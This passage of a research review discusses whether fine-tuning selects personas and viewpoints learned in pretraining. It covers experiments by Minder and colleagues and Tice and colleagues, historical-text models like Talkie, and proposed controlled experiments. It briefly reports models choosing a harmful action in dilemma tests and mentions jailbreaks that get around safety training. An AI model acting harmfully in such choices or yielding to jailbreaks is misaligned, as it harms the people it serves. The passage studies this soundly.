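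The main comparison varied when models trained on the comments. One model trained on them throughout pretraining, a second only in midtraining, and a third in both stages. Two other models trained without the comments, one on ordinary data and one that didn't learn from the harmful documents. All five then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered in the persona's style.

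The models whose training included the persona from the beginning followed the constitution best, especially on harder questions. Minder and colleagues also tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the conversations had targeted. The early model made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. It prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the midtraining model and the two models without comments prioritized learning and creativity. But adding comments only in midtraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The midtraining model resisted them at least as well as the early model.

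A smaller experiment in the paper comes closest to testing selection. For each of five articles of the constitution, Minder and colleagues removed every conversation that cited it, then fine-tuned the early model and the ordinary one on the rest. The ordinary model, which had never seen the missing articles, never cited them. The early model still cited them at 21% of its normal rate on average, and it cited four of the five. Fine-tuning on part of a persona had brought out another part that only the pretraining data contained.

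The selection account predicts this result, and here the researchers know exactly where the missing part came from. However, the effect is far from complete, and a model can cite an article without acting on its principle. The persona was also unusually easy to find, because it had its own marker in pretraining and the conversations imitated its habit of reflecting on principles. Text by real conservatives or socialists has no such marker on web pages, and a developer's fine-tuning data may not sound like either group.

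The early model's advantage on the moral dilemmas depended on a match between the two training stages. The model lost this advantage when Minder and colleagues kept the same user prompts but fine-tuned on ordinary assistant answers. Changing the marker had little effect. Under the mixture formula, ordinary answers are poor evidence for this persona, so they don't increase its weight. A model can therefore hold a viewpoint that doesn't appear after fine-tuning, if the examples don't sound like the persona that holds it.

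Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can choose a persona but can't install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. Their claim about values goes beyond their evidence. Their fine-tuning didn't give the ordinary model the persona's values, even when they raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 60%. But those examples were about harmful requests, and more direct training might have succeeded. Liu and colleagues used SFT to teach a model either party's survey answers, although such answers may be shallower than the values in Minder and colleagues' experiment.

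The results also don't test the patchwork idea. They show that a model can use a ready-made persona, but an ordinary assistant could still be either a patchwork or a single familiar type. A better test would add two artificial speakers to the pretraining data, each following half of the constitution, and fine-tune the model on a few principles from each half. If the model then also followed the remaining principles from both halves, it would have combined the speakers into a character that appeared nowhere in its data.

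### Whether the early text matters more

Tice and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained one model on stories about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of its training before post-training, using about a tenth as much artificial text. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. Before post-training, the late stories had the larger effect.

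The two experiments differ in how closely the added text resembled the test. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each covered question, and even the questions they didn't cover involved an AI system choosing between two actions. The comments in Minder and colleagues' data were about ordinary web pages, which were very different from the dilemmas in their test. Late training may be enough to change behaviour in situations close to the new text, while values that apply to distant subjects may need more time to develop. The jailbreak results fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying both the timing of the training and the similarity between the added text and the test in one experiment.

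Timing matters for political viewpoints because they are broad by definition. A model that learns a few party positions late in training might give the party's answers on those issues without connecting them to other issues. If so, the same opinions could behave like a latent viewpoint or like a list of facts, depending on when the model learned them.

### Models that have never read about the present

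Some researchers have pretrained models only on old text, which excludes every later viewpoint. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a second model trained on modern web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. Both are available to other researchers, and the download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, recommends the second model for controlled comparisons. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of earlier text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several more models trained on old text, including a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

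These models take on the attitudes of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of Classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces old views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes such a model towards a viewpoint its data lacks. A researcher could fine-tune Talkie and its twin on a few arguments for nuclear disarmament, a cause that didn't exist in 1930, and then test both on related questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

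Talkie would probably learn more slowly than its twin, but this could have causes other than lacking the viewpoint. Talkie would also have to learn what a nuclear weapon is, and its training text contains many errors from scanning old books. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from uncorrected scans as from clean copies. The experiment therefore needs a second viewpoint that both models have read about, such as support for free trade. Suppose Talkie needed 50 examples for free trade and 400 for disarmament, while its twin needed 20 and 40. Talkie would need eight times as many examples for disarmament as for free trade, but the twin would need only twice as many, and general slowness couldn't explain that difference.

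The measure would also have to separate opinions from period style. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, partly by comparing the probabilities they give to authentic and inauthentic answers. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that sounded modern. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on old text improved its results considerably, but this could reflect familiarity with how people wrote as well as better knowledge of how they thought.

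A cutoff date for the pretraining text also doesn't keep out all later influence. Talkie's developers filtered out later text, but the model can still give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Its post-training used modern Claude models as a judge and as a conversation partner, and an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such influence by restricting the answers in their fine-tuning data to words from historical documents.

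Even with a perfect cutoff, a model might form a later viewpoint by combining older ideas. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie some examples of computer programs, which its training text didn't cover, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a few very simple problems. Given a function that shifts letters forward by five places, it changed a plus to a minus to write one that shifts them back. Talkie might similarly put together part of the case for nuclear disarmament from pacifist pamphlets of the 1920s.

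### A cleaner removal experiment

Pretraining one model on modern text that includes a viewpoint and another on matched text without it would avoid most of the differences between Talkie and its twin, but the viewpoint is hard to remove. Minder and colleagues' 500 billion tokens contain about 500 million documents. If 10 million of them leaned right, a classifier that found 89% of those, as Ceron and colleagues' classifier did on web documents, would miss 1.1 million. Removing more text to be safe would also remove neutral reports and opponents' criticism, and the model might then do badly because it knew little about the subject.

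An invented viewpoint is easier to control, because researchers can add it to one collection and be certain that the other lacks it. They could write documents about a fictional country with twenty political disputes and two parties, using coin tosses to decide which party takes which side. One party's position on fishing rights would then give no logical clue to its position on the calendar. Three models would train on the same ordinary text, with different additions:

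- The first would read authors who each support one party on all twenty disputes.
- The second would read the same arguments, equally often, but with the positions shuffled among the authors so that no one follows a party.
- The third would read nothing about the country.

Andreas's artificial encyclopaedia had consistent authors much like those in the first collection, but his experiment had no fine-tuning stage. In this experiment, all three models would next train on one party's answers to questions about ten of the disputes, without the party's name, and then answer questions about the other ten. The fine-tuning data would explain both sides of every dispute so that the third model would at least understand the questions.

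If fine-tuning selects viewpoints, the first model should need only a few examples before it also gives the party's answers on the untrained disputes. The other two should stay near 50% on those disputes, however many examples they get, because nothing in their pretraining text connects the positions. The second model might still learn the ten trained answers faster than the third, and that difference would measure the benefit of pretraining on the separate arguments. If fine-tuning teaches each opinion from scratch, all three should learn the trained answers at about the same speed, and none should do better than chance on the untrained disputes.

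Researchers could use the same models to test whether a model can recombine viewpoints. They would fine-tune the models on one party's answers to five disputes about the economy and the other party's answers to five about religion. The first model might then give the one party's answers to the remaining economic disputes and the other's to the remaining religious ones, which would mean that it could combine parts of its viewpoints. Or it might give the same party's answers on both subjects and get half of the new answers wrong.

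The main difficulty is the amount of computing required, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor used for training AI. Adding the fictional country only at the end of pretraining would take much less, because all three models could share the earlier training. But this would assume that late text works as well as early text, which Minder and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Small models could also mislead. On the moral dilemmas, the persona's advantage over ordinary pretraining was only about 2 points in a version with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, compared with 18 in the larger version. Failing to find selection at the smaller scale would therefore be weak evidence against it.
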